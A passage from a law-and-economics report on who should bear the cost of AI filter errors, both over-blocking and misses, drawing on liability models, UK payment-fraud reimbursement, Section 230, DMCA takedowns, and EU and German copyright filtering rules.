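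The developer knows how often its filter flags questions about poisoning, and may have noticed that many of the flags come from hospitals, but it doesn't know that this question came from a doctor. The hospital knows that only its clinical staff can log in, and roughly how much harm a delay does. The doctor knows she has a patient to treat, and she can rephrase the question or phone a poison centre.

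Suppose 200 hospitals use the model, and the filter wrongly blocks 1,000 toxicology questions a year at each. If every block costs $20 of a doctor's time, the total is $4 million a year. Each hospital could instead spend $8,000 a year verifying its staff so that the developer can give them a looser filter, for a total of $1.6 million. Or the developer could spend $600,000 a year improving the classifier. If either measure alone would prevent all the wrong blocks, the developer would be the least-cost avoider.

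With fewer than 75 hospitals, verification would cost less than a better classifier. A small clinic with 100 blocks a year would spend $2,000 phoning the poison centre, so if the developer did nothing, the clinic would save money by putting up with the blocks rather than paying $8,000 for verification. The cheapest solution depends on how many customers have the same problem.

However, a better classifier probably wouldn't solve the whole problem. A poisoner could type exactly the same question as the doctor, and no classifier can separate two identical messages without information about who sent them. The hospital can easily supply that information. The doctor could also easily state her profession in the message, but the poisoner could make the same claim.

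The hospital can verify its staff, but only the developer can loosen the filter, so the hospital can't use what it knows unless the developer offers verified access. Under Hirschoff and Calabresi's test, that suggests the developer should bear the loss. Once the developer offers verified access on reasonable terms, a hospital that doesn't take it up is in a better position to prevent further blocks, and the loss should shift to the hospital.

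### A public chatbot that helps an attacker

A garden shop puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. A stranger who hasn't logged in gets it to explain how to make a poison, then uses the poison to injure a neighbour.

The developer knows how often its classifier misses such requests in tests and may have seen the same wording on other customers' sites, but it may not know that this chatbot belongs to a garden shop. The shop knows that its visitors are anonymous and that nearly all of them ask about plants, prices and delivery. The stranger knows what the poison is for, while the neighbour knows none of this and can't prevent the error.

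The shop could spend perhaps $3,000 to limit the chatbot to the shop's own products and cap the number of messages. It can be strict because it loses almost nothing by refusing to discuss chemistry. If wrongly blocking an off-topic question costs one cent instead of the $2 assumed earlier, and missing a harmful one still costs $10,000, the shop should block any off-topic question with more than about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being harmful, compared with 1 in 5,000 before. The developer couldn't apply that threshold to everyone, because its customers also include chemists and hospitals.

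For this one chatbot, the shop is probably the least-cost avoider. But if 10,000 small businesses ran similar chatbots, building their own limits would cost them $30 million in total. For $1 million, the developer might build a setting that keeps a chatbot on topic, and each business would then only have to turn it on. The cheapest way to prevent the harm would need both the developer and the businesses to act, and each would need a reason to do its part.

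The shop also can't do much about an attacker who moves on to another site. A person who tries the same request on 50 chatbots looks like an ordinary nuisance to each chatbot's owner. Only the developer could notice the pattern, if it keeps enough information to connect the attempts.

### Careless users and malicious users

The stranger could have prevented the poisoning by not committing it, so in a literal sense a malicious user is always the least-cost avoider. The law already holds attackers liable for the harm they do, but liability won't deter an attacker who expects to stay anonymous, has no assets to pay damages, or doesn't care. The practical question is which of the remaining parties can prevent the harm most cheaply and will respond to the prospect of paying for it.

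Honest users are different, because they want to avoid the harm too. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to unblock a drain, and the filter misses an answer that involves mixing two dangerous products. The user could have checked the labels in a minute, worth perhaps 30 cents. But if 10 million people a year ask similar questions, their checking costs $3 million. The developer may be able to catch the dangerous answers for much less. Some people will also forget to check, however often the chatbot reminds them.

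A precaution that works against careless users may be useless against malicious ones. A chatbot that asks "What do you need this for?" may make a curious teenager think again, but an attacker will lie. Attackers also adapt to each new defense, so the developer has to keep spending to stay ahead of them, whereas a fix for a common mistake may last for years. This makes the case for developer liability weaker for malicious use than for honest mistakes. Among malicious uses, the case is strongest for those the developer could have foreseen and prevented cheaply, and much weaker for an ingenious attack that nobody had thought of.

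A court could hold both the developer and the attacker liable, and let the developer recover from the attacker what it paid the victim, if the attacker has any money. The developer would in effect insure the victim against attackers who can't pay.

### A model of experts and developers

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, analyse a related problem mathematically. An expert, such as a doctor, takes advice from an AI system that sometimes hallucinates, meaning it gives a confident answer with no sound basis. The expert can check the advice, and the developer can make the system more accurate. The problem is to decide which of them should pay when bad advice harms someone else.

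The expert chooses between a safe option, such as an established drug, and a risky one, such as surgery. The safe option is worth zero. The risky one brings the expert a benefit *V*, but with probability *q* it harms the patient by *H*, which is larger than *V*. If that happens, the expert also suffers a loss *d*, which covers damage to their reputation and their concern for the patient. In most of the paper, *q* is high enough that surgery isn't worthwhile without further evidence in its favour.

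The AI system recommends one of the two options. With probability *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) the system is reliable and its recommendation is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. It is therefore right with probability

*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/2 = (1 + *ρ*)/2

The expert can spend *k* to check the recommendation, which exposes a hallucination with probability *m*. Everyone knows the developer's baseline accuracy, and the developer can pay to raise it, but the expert can't see whether the developer has done so.

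If the expert is liable, they bear all the consequences of their choice, so they check whenever it is worthwhile and choose surgery only when it makes sense. But the developer has no reason to improve the system, because experts can't see the improvement and won't pay more for it. Accuracy therefore stays at the baseline.

If the developer is liable whenever an expert follows a favourable recommendation and harm results, it does invest. When experts don't check, it raises accuracy until the cost of a further small increase, per unit of accuracy, reaches

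*q* × *H* / 2

The 2 is there because half of all hallucinations are correct by luck. When experts check, the developer invests less, because they catch some errors for it. Even when experts don't check, the developer invests less than would be best for society, because it overlooks part of what the expert gains from better advice.

Developer liability can also make the expert careless. An expert with little to lose from a bad outcome follows every favourable recommendation without checking it. One with a lot to lose may still check, perhaps more than is worthwhile. Some experts become too cautious, choosing the safe option because they know they won't check the advice and don't trust it unchecked. If they had been liable, they would have checked and sometimes chosen the riskier option.

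The paper illustrates the choice between the two rules with an example. In thousands of dollars, *V* is 4, *H* is 20, *d* is 4 and *k* is 0.2. The risky option does harm 30 percent of the time, and a check exposes 80 percent of hallucinations. The table shows results from the model's formulas at three levels of baseline accuracy. The net gain is per decision, after subtracting the harm to the patient and the costs of checking and improving the system.

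| Baseline accuracy (*ρ*) | If the expert is liable | Net gain | If the developer is liable | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Expert checks, accuracy stays at 50 percent | $1,120 | No checks, accuracy rises to 63 percent | $990 |
| 80 percent | Expert checks, accuracy stays at 80 percent | $2,040 | No checks, accuracy rises to 89 percent | $2,190 |
| 90 percent | No checks, accuracy stays at 90 percent | $2,360 | No checks, accuracy rises to 98 percent | $2,600 |

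With these numbers, developer liability becomes the better rule once baseline accuracy reaches about 65 percent. A liable expert would keep checking until accuracy reached about 89 percent, but from 65 percent upwards those checks do less good than the developer's extra investment. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that expert liability can be better only when it leads the expert to make worthwhile checks, and that developer liability is always better once the baseline is high enough. In their model, developer liability is also always better when the risky option was already worthwhile without advice, because the expert then behaves the same way under both rules.

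The paper also considers a rule under which the developer pays only if the expert checked. This rule encourages experts to check, sometimes too much, and gives the developer a reason to invest as long as they do. But when the system becomes so accurate that experts stop checking, the developer no longer pays and stops investing. Courts would also need proof that the expert had checked, and sometimes of what the check found. If the developer and the expert split the damages instead, giving the expert a larger share improves the expert's decisions but reduces the developer's investment.

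Progress doesn't always help in this model. If experts get better at catching hallucinations, the developer may rely on them and invest too little. A better baseline can also reduce the total gain if it leads experts to stop making checks that were still useful.

### What carries over to filters

De Chiara and colleagues model hallucinations in a system without a filter. The expert in their model is honest and would prefer that nobody got hurt. A malicious user would check an answer to make sure that the dangerous instructions work, so the paper's results on checking don't apply to attacks.

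The conflict between a deployer's care and a developer's investment does carry over. If deployers paid for every miss, the garden shop would have good reason to keep its chatbot on topic, but a developer whose customers couldn't judge its classifier would gain little by improving it. If developers paid instead, they would invest in better classifiers, but some shops would stop supervising their chatbots. There is a case for making deployers liable while classifiers are poor and a deployer's precautions catch a lot, but it weakens as classifiers improve.

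In the model, a liable expert who could see the system's true accuracy would pay more for a better system, so the developer would invest the right amount without being liable itself. The same reasoning applies to over-blocking, because a hospital already bears much of the harm when a filter blocks its doctors. It would pay more for a filter that blocked them less often if it could tell which filter did. Giving hospitals reliable error rates for clinical questions might therefore reduce over-blocking without any new liability.

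In their model, De Chiara and colleagues assume that both parties can pay damages in full, and that they don't write contracts dividing the damages or rewarding checks. They acknowledge that the best rule would change if either party couldn't pay in full. A small shop might well be unable to pay if someone used its chatbot to poison several people.

### Britain's equal split for payment fraud

British banks have tested shared liability on a large scale for authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money to an account the criminal controls. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can refuse customers who took too little care, unless those customers were vulnerable, and can deduct up to £100 from a claim.

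The sending and receiving banks can each prevent some frauds that the other can't. The sending bank knows its customer's habits and can warn the customer or hold an unusual payment. The receiving bank can spot an account that takes in money from strangers and quickly passes it on. Before the rule, many sending banks reimbursed victims under a voluntary code, but receiving banks generally paid nothing.

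Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, found that annual losses were about 21 percent, or £73 million, lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. The five firms that had received the most fraud as a share of their total payments cut that share by 52 to 94 percent. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 percent, and some didn't cut it at all. One firm outside the voluntary code said the prospect of paying victims had led its chief executive to review its fraud controls, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment."

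This is good evidence that firms respond when they have to pay, but it doesn't prove that the rule caused the whole fall. The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison. Firms with unusually high fraud rates might also have improved somewhat without the rule.

The rule cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for preventing fraud, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Some fraud probably moved to payments the rule doesn't cover, such as those sent abroad, where scam losses rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, and if scams that victims are slow to report fell as much as the others, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still considers a net benefit likely, because fraud would probably have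 grown without the rule.

These totals also leave out the banks' equivalent of over-blocking. Firms now delay or question more payments, mainly those they consider risky, and some of those payments are legitimate. The regulator had earlier estimated that such delays would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year, and the upper figure would cancel most or all of the £17 million to £29 million benefit. The rule makes banks pay for the frauds they miss but not for the legitimate payments they delay, so they have the same reason to be too strict as a developer that pays only for what its filter misses.

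UK Finance (2022), the banks' trade association, warned that customers who expected a refund whatever they did would have no incentive to protect themselves. Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become less careful, but only 24 percent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the policy, so most had no reason to change their behaviour. Firms rejected only about 3 percent of claims by value for lack of caution, but they told Frontier Economics that the caution standard was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless.

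An equal split also halves each firm's incentive to prevent fraud. Suppose a receiving bank could prevent £100 of fraud by spending £60. The precaution is worthwhile overall, but the bank would save only £50, so it would lose £10. The sending bank would also save £50 and could in principle contribute, but even well-resourced banks that deal with each other every day have found cooperation hard. Frontier Economics reports that efforts to mandate data sharing have stalled, and that sharing may cost smaller firms more relative to what they expect to gain.

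The rule also leaves out companies that might prevent many scams more cheaply than banks. About 69 percent of the scams, accounting for 30 percent of the money lost, start on online platforms, and others start with calls and texts. The regulator can't impose a financial incentive on social media or telecom companies, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. Critics quoted in Payment Expert's *UK's APP fraud rules branded an 'expensive refund mechanism'* (2026) complain that the policy doesn't stop the scams themselves. Refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest since the rule began, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). Some of that money will be for older scams that victims took months to notice, so the record total doesn't show that fraud is rising again.

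Developers and deployers could split the cost of misses in the same way, which would give both some reason to take care. But banks can usually trace a fraudulent payment between accounts and see exactly how much the victim lost. When someone uses a chatbot's advice to hurt a neighbour, investigators may never find the conversation, and without it nobody would know which two companies should pay.

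## What happened to filtering under platform immunity and notice rules?

For most kinds of harm, US law frees online platforms from liability for what their users post and for what the platforms choose to remove. For copyright, it frees them only if they take material down when someone complains. The first rule let platforms filter as little as they liked, so some preventable harm stayed online. The copyright rule gave them a reason to remove material without checking whether it was lawful.

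### Why Congress protected filters

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, after two court decisions in New York had made it legally safer for an online service to filter nothing than to filter and miss something. In 1991, a federal court held that CompuServe, an early online service, wasn't responsible for content it carried without knowing about it. In 1995, a state court held that a competitor, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's libellous posts because it screened its message boards.

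Section 230 removed that risk with three separate protections.

| Provision | Whom it protects | Error it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| (c)(1) | An online service that would otherwise count as the publisher or speaker of someone else's content | Under-blocking |
| (c)(2)(A) | A service that in good faith restricts material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable" | Over-blocking |
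| (c)(2)(B) | A company that gives others the technical means to restrict such material | Over-blocking |

Courts have read the first protection very broadly. The operator of a message board isn't liable for a defamatory post even if it refuses the victim's request to remove the post (Wu, 2011, *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*). Section 230 doesn't affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, and whether it covers text that an AI model writes is a separate question.

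### How far the shield for filter makers goes

The third protection doesn't mention good faith, and it has shielded a filter maker accused of blocking software that users wanted. Zango offered free videos, games and music to people who installed its advertising software. Kaspersky's security program classified that software as malicious and blocked it. Zango complained that people who clicked "Allow" still couldn't download the software, while products from McAfee and Norton warned users but let them proceed. In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Kaspersky was immune whether or not its customers could override the block. Unhappy customers could uninstall the program and buy a less restrictive one.

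Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but pointed out that people can switch only if they know about the blocking. He imagined a web browser that silently removed search results critical of the browser's maker. Anthropic's hidden restriction on Fable 5 raised the same problem.

Ten years later, the Ninth Circuit limited this immunity in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), a case between two companies that sold competing security software. In 2016, Malwarebytes had begun to flag programs that users didn't seem to like, including two of Enigma's most popular products. The court held that "otherwise objectionable" doesn't include software that a company blocks to hurt a competitor. It found Enigma's allegations sufficient for the case to continue but didn't decide whether Malwarebytes had done this. The dissenting judge saw nothing in the statute to support an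 exception for competitors.

Under these two decisions, a company that supplies filtering tools is unlikely to be held liable for an honest mistake, but it may have to defend its motives when it blocks a rival. This limit on immunity doesn't help a customer whose filter is merely inaccurate. It could matter for a filter that blocks requests to build competing AI models, although it would be hard to judge a developer that had both safety and commercial reasons for blocking them.

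### Notice and takedown

Copyright has its own rules, in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A platform that hosts users' files doesn't owe damages for the users' infringements if it meets certain conditions. These include promptly removing material when a copyright owner sends a valid notice and having a policy for dealing with repeat infringers. The platform doesn't have to decide whether the owner's complaint is correct.

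The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice stating that the removal was a mistake. The platform must then restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. On YouTube, owners sue in fewer than 1 percent of such cases, according to a 2021 article on the piracy news site TorrentFreak, *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. A counter-notice usually works, but the material can stay offline for weeks. The sender also has to give a name and address and accept the authority of a US court, which may deter someone who has done nothing wrong.

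The penalty for false notices is weak. Section 512(f) makes people liable for damages only if they "knowingly" misrepresent that material infringes. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a case about a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, the Ninth Circuit held that before sending a notice, copyright owners must consider fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission, for instance for criticism or parody. But the court also held that senders are not liable if they honestly believed the use was unlawful, even if that belief was unreasonable, so a careless sender will usually pay nothing.

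A platform that receives a notice has good reason to remove the post without checking the claim, unless the post earns a lot of money. Ignoring a valid notice may leave the platform owing substantial damages, but if the notice is false, it usually loses only a user's post by complying.

### How much lawful material comes down

The best-known evidence comes from *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), which examined a sample of the requests that copyright owners had sent to Google Search. An earlier article on the project, *The rise of the robo notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015), describes the sample as about 1,800 of the 108 million requests that Google received over six months in 2013. The researchers looked at the targeted material themselves, which people often don't do when one automated system sends notices to another.

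TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"* reports that 28 percent of the sampled requests were found questionable. Google was acting on 97.5 percent of all requests at the time. If it treated the sampled requests the same way, it rejected only 2.5 percent of them, so it must have acted on at least nine in ten of the questionable ones.

The study doesn't show that 28 percent of the removals were unlawful or mistaken, because a questionable request can still be valid. Automation isn't the only cause of errors. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders were worse on average than automated ones, but he blamed automation for a volume of requests that makes human review difficult or impossible. That volume has since grown enormously. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google Search processed more than five billion requests in 2025, many of them for pages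 it had never listed.

Researchers know much less about unlawful material that platforms wrongly leave up. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021), which keeps a list of studies on over-removal, says it would like more data from copyright owners, people suing for defamation and others harmed by what stays online. The existing studies show that notice rules cause over-removal, but not that over-removal does more harm than under-removal.

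YouTube also runs Content ID, a filter that compares uploads with files supplied by copyright owners. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track its audience or collect its advertising revenue. YouTube's transparency report for 2025 counts roughly 2.5 billion copyright claims. Uploaders disputed 0.51 percent of them, or nearly 13 million, and 67 percent of those disputes, more than 8 million, ended in the uploader's favour.

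Neither percentage is an error rate. Uploaders may not dispute a mistaken claim because they don't notice it, or because a dispute can end in a formal removal request and a penalty against their channel. The 67 percent may include disputes that uploaders won over valid claims, since an owner who doesn't answer within 30 days loses the claim, as YouTube explains in *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*.

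Most claims also do less damage than a removal. In 2024, copyright owners chose to take the advertising revenue in more than 90 percent of cases, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Like a fallback to a weaker AI model, this leaves someone affected by a mistake better off than a refusal would. It may also hide mistakes, because someone who posts a holiday video without expecting to earn money from it has little reason to dispute even a wrong claim.

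### Collateral censorship

Legal scholars call this kind of over-removal collateral censorship, in which a private company suppresses other people's speech because it fears liability for carrying it. All liability for speech discourages some speech, but Wu argues that the particular problem with intermediaries is that they suppress more than the speakers themselves would under the same liability. A journalist who uncovers fraud at a company may accept some risk of a lawsuit to publish the story. The website that hosts the story could face the same lawsuit but gains perhaps a few cents from advertising.

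*Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (Hamdani, 2002) describes how Metallica sued Yale University in April 2000 because students were using its network to share music through Napster. Yale quickly blocked Napster. Some of the files might have been lawful to share, but Yale gained little from them, and the students bore most of the loss. Grimmelmann and Zhang later modelled the same conflict.

Competition could reduce the problem if users left providers that blocked too much. Hamdani thinks this works in some markets and not in others, so the law should vary with the provider's incentives. Hamdani suggests three approaches:

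- Courts could hold providers strictly liable but reduce the damages. This works only if the provider loses money on each item it removes. An auction site that takes a 10 percent commission could pay 10 percent of the harm, for example, so that it would bear the same share of both errors.
- Lawmakers could regulate the terms between providers and users, to help them reach agreements that avoid excessive blocking.
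- The state could decide how much monitoring is enough, either by regulation or through negligence law.

How well the first approach works for AI developers depends on how they charge. A developer paid per token loses some revenue when it blocks a request, unless it also charges for blocked requests. One that sells a flat monthly subscription loses nothing immediately and saves the cost of generating an answer. It loses money only if enough frustrated customers cancel, so it could still block too much even if damages were reduced.

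### The harm that immunity leaves in place

Immunity removes the legal pressure on platforms to prevent harm along with the pressure to over-block. *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, a white paper from the International Center for Law and Economics, argues that Section 230 departs too far from the ordinary rules for intermediaries. Elsewhere, the law sometimes holds a business responsible for harm done by others when it is the least-cost avoider, the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Online, the person who did the harm may be anonymous or in another country, so a victim who can sue only that person often recovers nothing.

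The paper accepts that more liability would suppress some lawful speech. It argues that even valuable speech doesn't have infinite value, and that the right comparison is between the speech lost and the harm prevented. The same comparison applies to setting a filter's threshold. But the paper doesn't quantify either the loss or the benefit, so it supports considering reform without showing how much liability would be worthwhile.

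The paper proposes a duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable illegal acts by users. For defamation, a platform would be liable only if it failed to remove a post that it knew or should have known was defamatory. To prevent a flood of lawsuits, a body overseen by a government agency would certify moderation standards. A platform that followed them could usually get a case dismissed early, and a victim would need specific evidence that it hadn't followed them. The proposal would keep the existing protection for removals. To avoid the mistake of the Prodigy decision, it also wouldn't treat moderation itself as proof that a platform knew about everything it left up.

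The duty concerns only harm that gets through, so a platform could satisfy it by removing far too much content. The certified standards could also limit over-blocking, but only if the people who wrote them chose to measure it.

### A model of copyright filters

*Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* (De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, 2024; published in *Information Economics and Policy* in 2025) presents a model that tries to account for both errors. De Chiara and Manna also worked on the model of experts and AI hallucinations described earlier.

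In the copyright model, a platform decides how strict to make its filter. A stricter filter catches more infringing uploads but blocks more lawful ones. The copyright owner finds some of the infringing uploads that get through and sends notices. Under a safe harbour, the platform can always avoid damages by removing what the owner finds. Filtering only spares it from processing some notices, and it loses advertising revenue on everything the filter blocks. It therefore has too little reason to filter if the harm is large and owners miss many infringements.

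Suppose 900 of every 1,000 uploads are lawful and 100 infringe. A slightly stricter filter would block 10 more infringing uploads and 9 more lawful ones. Copyright owners find half of all infringements on their own, so 5 of those 10 would have been removed anyway. The other 5 would have stayed up and done $1,000 of harm each. Each upload that stays up is worth $20 to the platform and $50 to the uploader and viewers combined, and each notice costs the platform $10 to process. These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the model.

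| Effect of the stricter filter | For society | For the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented (5 uploads) | +$5,000 | $0 |
| Notices avoided (5) | +$50 | +$50 |
| Advertising lost (14 uploads) | −$280 | −$280 |
| Value lost to viewers and uploaders (14 uploads) | −$700 | $0 |
| Total before the cost of the filter | +$4,070 | −$230 |

The stricter filter is worthwhile for society if it costs less than $4,070, but the platform won't adopt it even if it is free. The paper's remedy is a charge, paid to the state, each time a notice leads to a removal. The right amount is

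charge = (harm prevented − value lost to viewers and uploaders) / notices avoided

Here the right charge per notice is ($5,000 − $700) / 5, or $860. Avoiding five notices would then save the platform another $4,300, bringing its gain to $4,070, equal to society's. If lawmakers ignored viewers and uploaders, they would set the charge at $1,000, and the platform would have a reason to filter too strictly. If the filter blocked 45 lawful uploads instead of 9, the right charge would fall to $500.

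The charge reflects the value of lawful work that the filter blocks, but it doesn't compensate anyone whose work is blocked. In the paper's numerical example, the remedy raises total welfare by 38 percent compared with current policy. The copyright owner gains, while the platform, viewers and uploaders lose.

The charge also works badly if many notices are wrong, because the number of notices is then a poor measure of the filter. Owners can pay for more accurate detection, but they have no reason to if platforms obey every notice. In the model, raising the damages that platforms face can worsen this by making them less willing to challenge a doubtful notice in court.

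De Chiara and colleagues therefore add a penalty for owners who lose such a challenge, and its size depends on what owners collect when they win. In one example, an infringement does 1,000 units of harm. If the owner can collect all 1,000 by winning, it should pay about 670 for losing. If losing owners pay nothing, winning owners should collect only about 12. With the right amounts, few cases would reach court, because owners would check before sending a notice.

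To apply the theory, regulators would need to know the harm from undetected infringements and the value of lawful work that nobody sees. In the model, if the platform can separately pay to reduce wrongful blocks, no single charge will give it the right incentives for both strictness and accuracy.

### When the filter comes from a supplier

Many platforms buy their copyright filters. Facebook, Twitch and Vimeo, for example, have used software from Audible Magic. In an extension of the model, the platform stays liable and pays the supplier. If a contract can specify how strict the filter must be, nothing else changes. If the platform can't verify the strictness, it has to reward the supplier for each item the filter flags. A strict filter then costs the platform more, so the platform chooses a looser one, and the charge has to be higher to compensate.

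Another problem is that paying for each flag rewards the supplier for flagging lawful work. The paper suggests also paying the supplier when approved material stays up. But if the supplier has enough bargaining power to take the platform's whole profit, the original charge is still correct.

A business that builds on someone else's AI model is in a similar position to a platform that buys its filter. It often can't tell whether the filter is too strict or too loose, and if the law made it liable for what the filter missed, it would have to rely on the developer's classifier. Payment terms also affect the developer's incentives. For example, Anthropic charges for some blocked biology requests, which slightly weakens its financial incentive to avoid over-blocking.

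### What carries over when the developer's model writes the answer

The case for immunity is weaker for AI developers than for platforms, because a developer's own model produces the answer, while platforms carry what other people write. Wu would deny immunity to a party with the interests of an original speaker. He would also allow liability specific to the intermediary, such as for breaking a promise to scan email for viruses. By the same reasoning, a developer that promises a customer a working filter should be liable for breaking that promise, even if a malicious user causes the damage.

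The developer produces the answer, but most of its value still goes to the user, so the developer has less interest in it than a speaker has in their own words. Denying developers immunity would therefore give victims someone to sue, but it wouldn't protect people with harmless requests from over-blocking.

Notice rules carry over less well to chatbots. A copyright owner can search YouTube for stolen songs, but a fraud victim can't search other people's conversations with a chatbot. Removing a video also stops it from doing further harm, whereas a developer can't take back instructions someone has already used. Notices could still help with weaknesses that outsiders discover. For instance, the law could make a developer liable if it failed to act within a reasonable time after a researcher reported a way around its filter.

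A charge for each detected miss would be hard to set. In the copyright example, owners found half of the infringements. If investigators traced only one harmful AI answer in 100, and each did $10,000 of damage, covering all the harm would take a charge of about $1 million per traced case, before any reduction for the harmless requests that a stricter filter would block. Small developers might be unable to pay that, and large ones would have a strong reason to stop looking for misuse, since much of what the public knows about it comes from developers' own investigations. De Chiara and colleagues leave open how to get platforms to report honestly when the reports determine what they pay.

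## Can the law regulate a filter's accuracy directly?

Lawmakers have tried to regulate filter errors directly, mostly for copyright and child abuse images, but they have rarely set a maximum error rate. Most of their rules require companies to catch what they can without blocking lawful material, and let the companies set the threshold. Germany's copyright law sets numerical limits on what a filter may block, but not on how often it may be wrong. There is little evidence that any of these rules reduced over-blocking.

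### Two duties in European copyright law

Under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, platforms that make money from large amounts of user uploads, such as YouTube, are directly liable when those uploads infringe copyright. A platform can avoid liability by making its best efforts to get a licence, to block works that right holders have identified, and to remove infringing uploads that right holders report and keep them from reappearing. Homar points out in *Algorithmic Enforcement of Copyright* (2023) that the duty to block begins when a right holder supplies reference files. A platform may therefore have to filter before any infringement occurs, whereas under the US notice rules it can wait for a complaint.

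The same article forbids platforms from blocking lawful uploads, including quotations and parodies. A filter that compares files can't reliably meet both requirements. Keller, who works for the copyright reform group Communia, describes how Facebook and YouTube blocked reporting from an anti-racism protest in the US because songs by 2Pac and Marvin Gaye were playing behind an interview. The filters recognised the songs correctly but couldn't determine whether the use was legitimate. Companies that sell these filters say fewer than 1 percent of matches are false, but that figure excludes mistakes like this one, where the match was correct.

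In its *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice refused Poland's request to strike down the duty to filter. The Court accepted that platforms in practice have to use automatic filters and that this restricts free expression, but it found the directive's safeguards sufficient. It also held that a filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads would violate free expression, and that the law can't require a platform to block material if the platform would have to assess independently whether the material was unlawful.

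Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, who advised the Court on the case, had come closer to an accuracy standard. In his opinion, a negligible number of wrongful blocks would be acceptable, but platforms shouldn't use a filter if the best available technology still produced a significant rate of them. The Court didn't adopt this part of his advice. It told platforms to prefer misses to wrongful blocks in doubtful cases, but didn't say how many of either are too many.

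### Germany's 15 seconds

German lawmakers turned this principle into a rule that a machine can apply. Under the *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021), Germany's law on platforms' copyright liability, a platform must presume that an upload is lawful if it combines less than half of someone else's work with other material, uses only a short extract, and earns the user little or nothing. The extract may be at most 15 seconds of video or audio, or 160 characters of text. An image may be shown in full if it is no larger than 125 kilobytes.

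If an extract is longer than this, the platform has to tell the user that it is about to block the upload and let them flag it as lawful. The table shows how the rules work when a film studio has asked a platform to block its film.

| Upload | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| The whole film | Block it |
| An amateur review with a 12-second clip | Publish it and tell the studio |
| The same review with a 40-second clip | Block it unless the user flags it as lawful |
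| Either review, after a trusted studio has had a person check it and objects that it seriously harms sales | Block it until someone decides the complaint |

The presumption has an exception for films and broadcasts being shown for the first time, such as live sports. If the right holder asks, the platform can block even short clips until the broadcast ends. Much of a live match's value is gone by the next day, so a complaint decided within a week would come too late.

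The loss is shared while a dispute is pending. The platform pays authors a reasonable fee, through the societies that collect royalties, for the extracts it presumes lawful, but it isn't liable for infringement until someone decides the complaint or the one-week deadline passes. After that, it owes damages only if it was at fault in handling the complaint. Users are also protected during the dispute if they posted a short extract, but not if they flagged a longer one. The right holder bears whatever loss the fee doesn't cover. Because the platform pays a fee for publishing a doubtful clip instead of facing a lawsuit, it has much less reason to block when in doubt.

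Impartial people, not machines, must decide the complaints. Under German law, anyone who negligently demands a block by claiming a work that belongs to someone else, or to nobody, must also compensate both the platform and the user. In the US, the sender of a false notice owes damages only if they knew it was false. The German rule would suit another case that Keller describes, in which NBC Universal and National Geographic claimed NASA's footage of a rocket launch, which anyone could use.

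### What platforms did

The German law took effect on August 1, 2021. For *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?*, Brieske and Peukert collected 514 documents from the websites of eight platforms, including YouTube, TikTok and Facebook, in four rounds between July and November 2021. They checked the documents for six duties, including filtering, letting users flag lawful uploads, and punishing misuse.

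No platform had clearly met all six by November. Most already had filters, and four of them added or expanded tools for right holders during the study. None clearly offered a way to flag an upload before it was blocked. Facebook let users confirm that they were allowed to use material, but only after Facebook had removed it.

Brieske and Peukert think the penalties may explain the difference. A platform that filters too little can owe damages, but under the German law, a platform that repeatedly blocks lawful uploads faces at most a court order to stop, and only a users' association can request that order. They conclude that users' rights need effective enforcement, possibly including penalties imposed by the state.

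The study covers only about four months, during which Poland's case was still pending, so global platforms had reason to wait before redesigning their systems for one country. The researchers also read the platforms' public statements but didn't upload test files, so they could have missed platforms that blocked less than before without announcing it. But users can't use a flag they don't know exists, and nothing in the study suggests that over-blocking fell.

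### Ofcom's balance between precision and recall

In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires online services to tackle illegal content, and the regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice describing how they can comply. The codes recommend hash matching, in which software converts a known illegal image into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares new uploads with a database of these hashes. With perceptual hashing, similar images have similar hashes, so the software can also catch a copy that someone has cropped or recoloured. The service has to decide how similar two hashes must be to count as a match, and that decision works like a filter's threshold.

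Under Ofcom's first codes, in force since March 2025, services should strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall (the detection rate). They should consider the risk of child abuse images on their own platform, the share of matches that are wrong, and how well their checks find those mistakes. Ofcom doesn't give a number for either measure.

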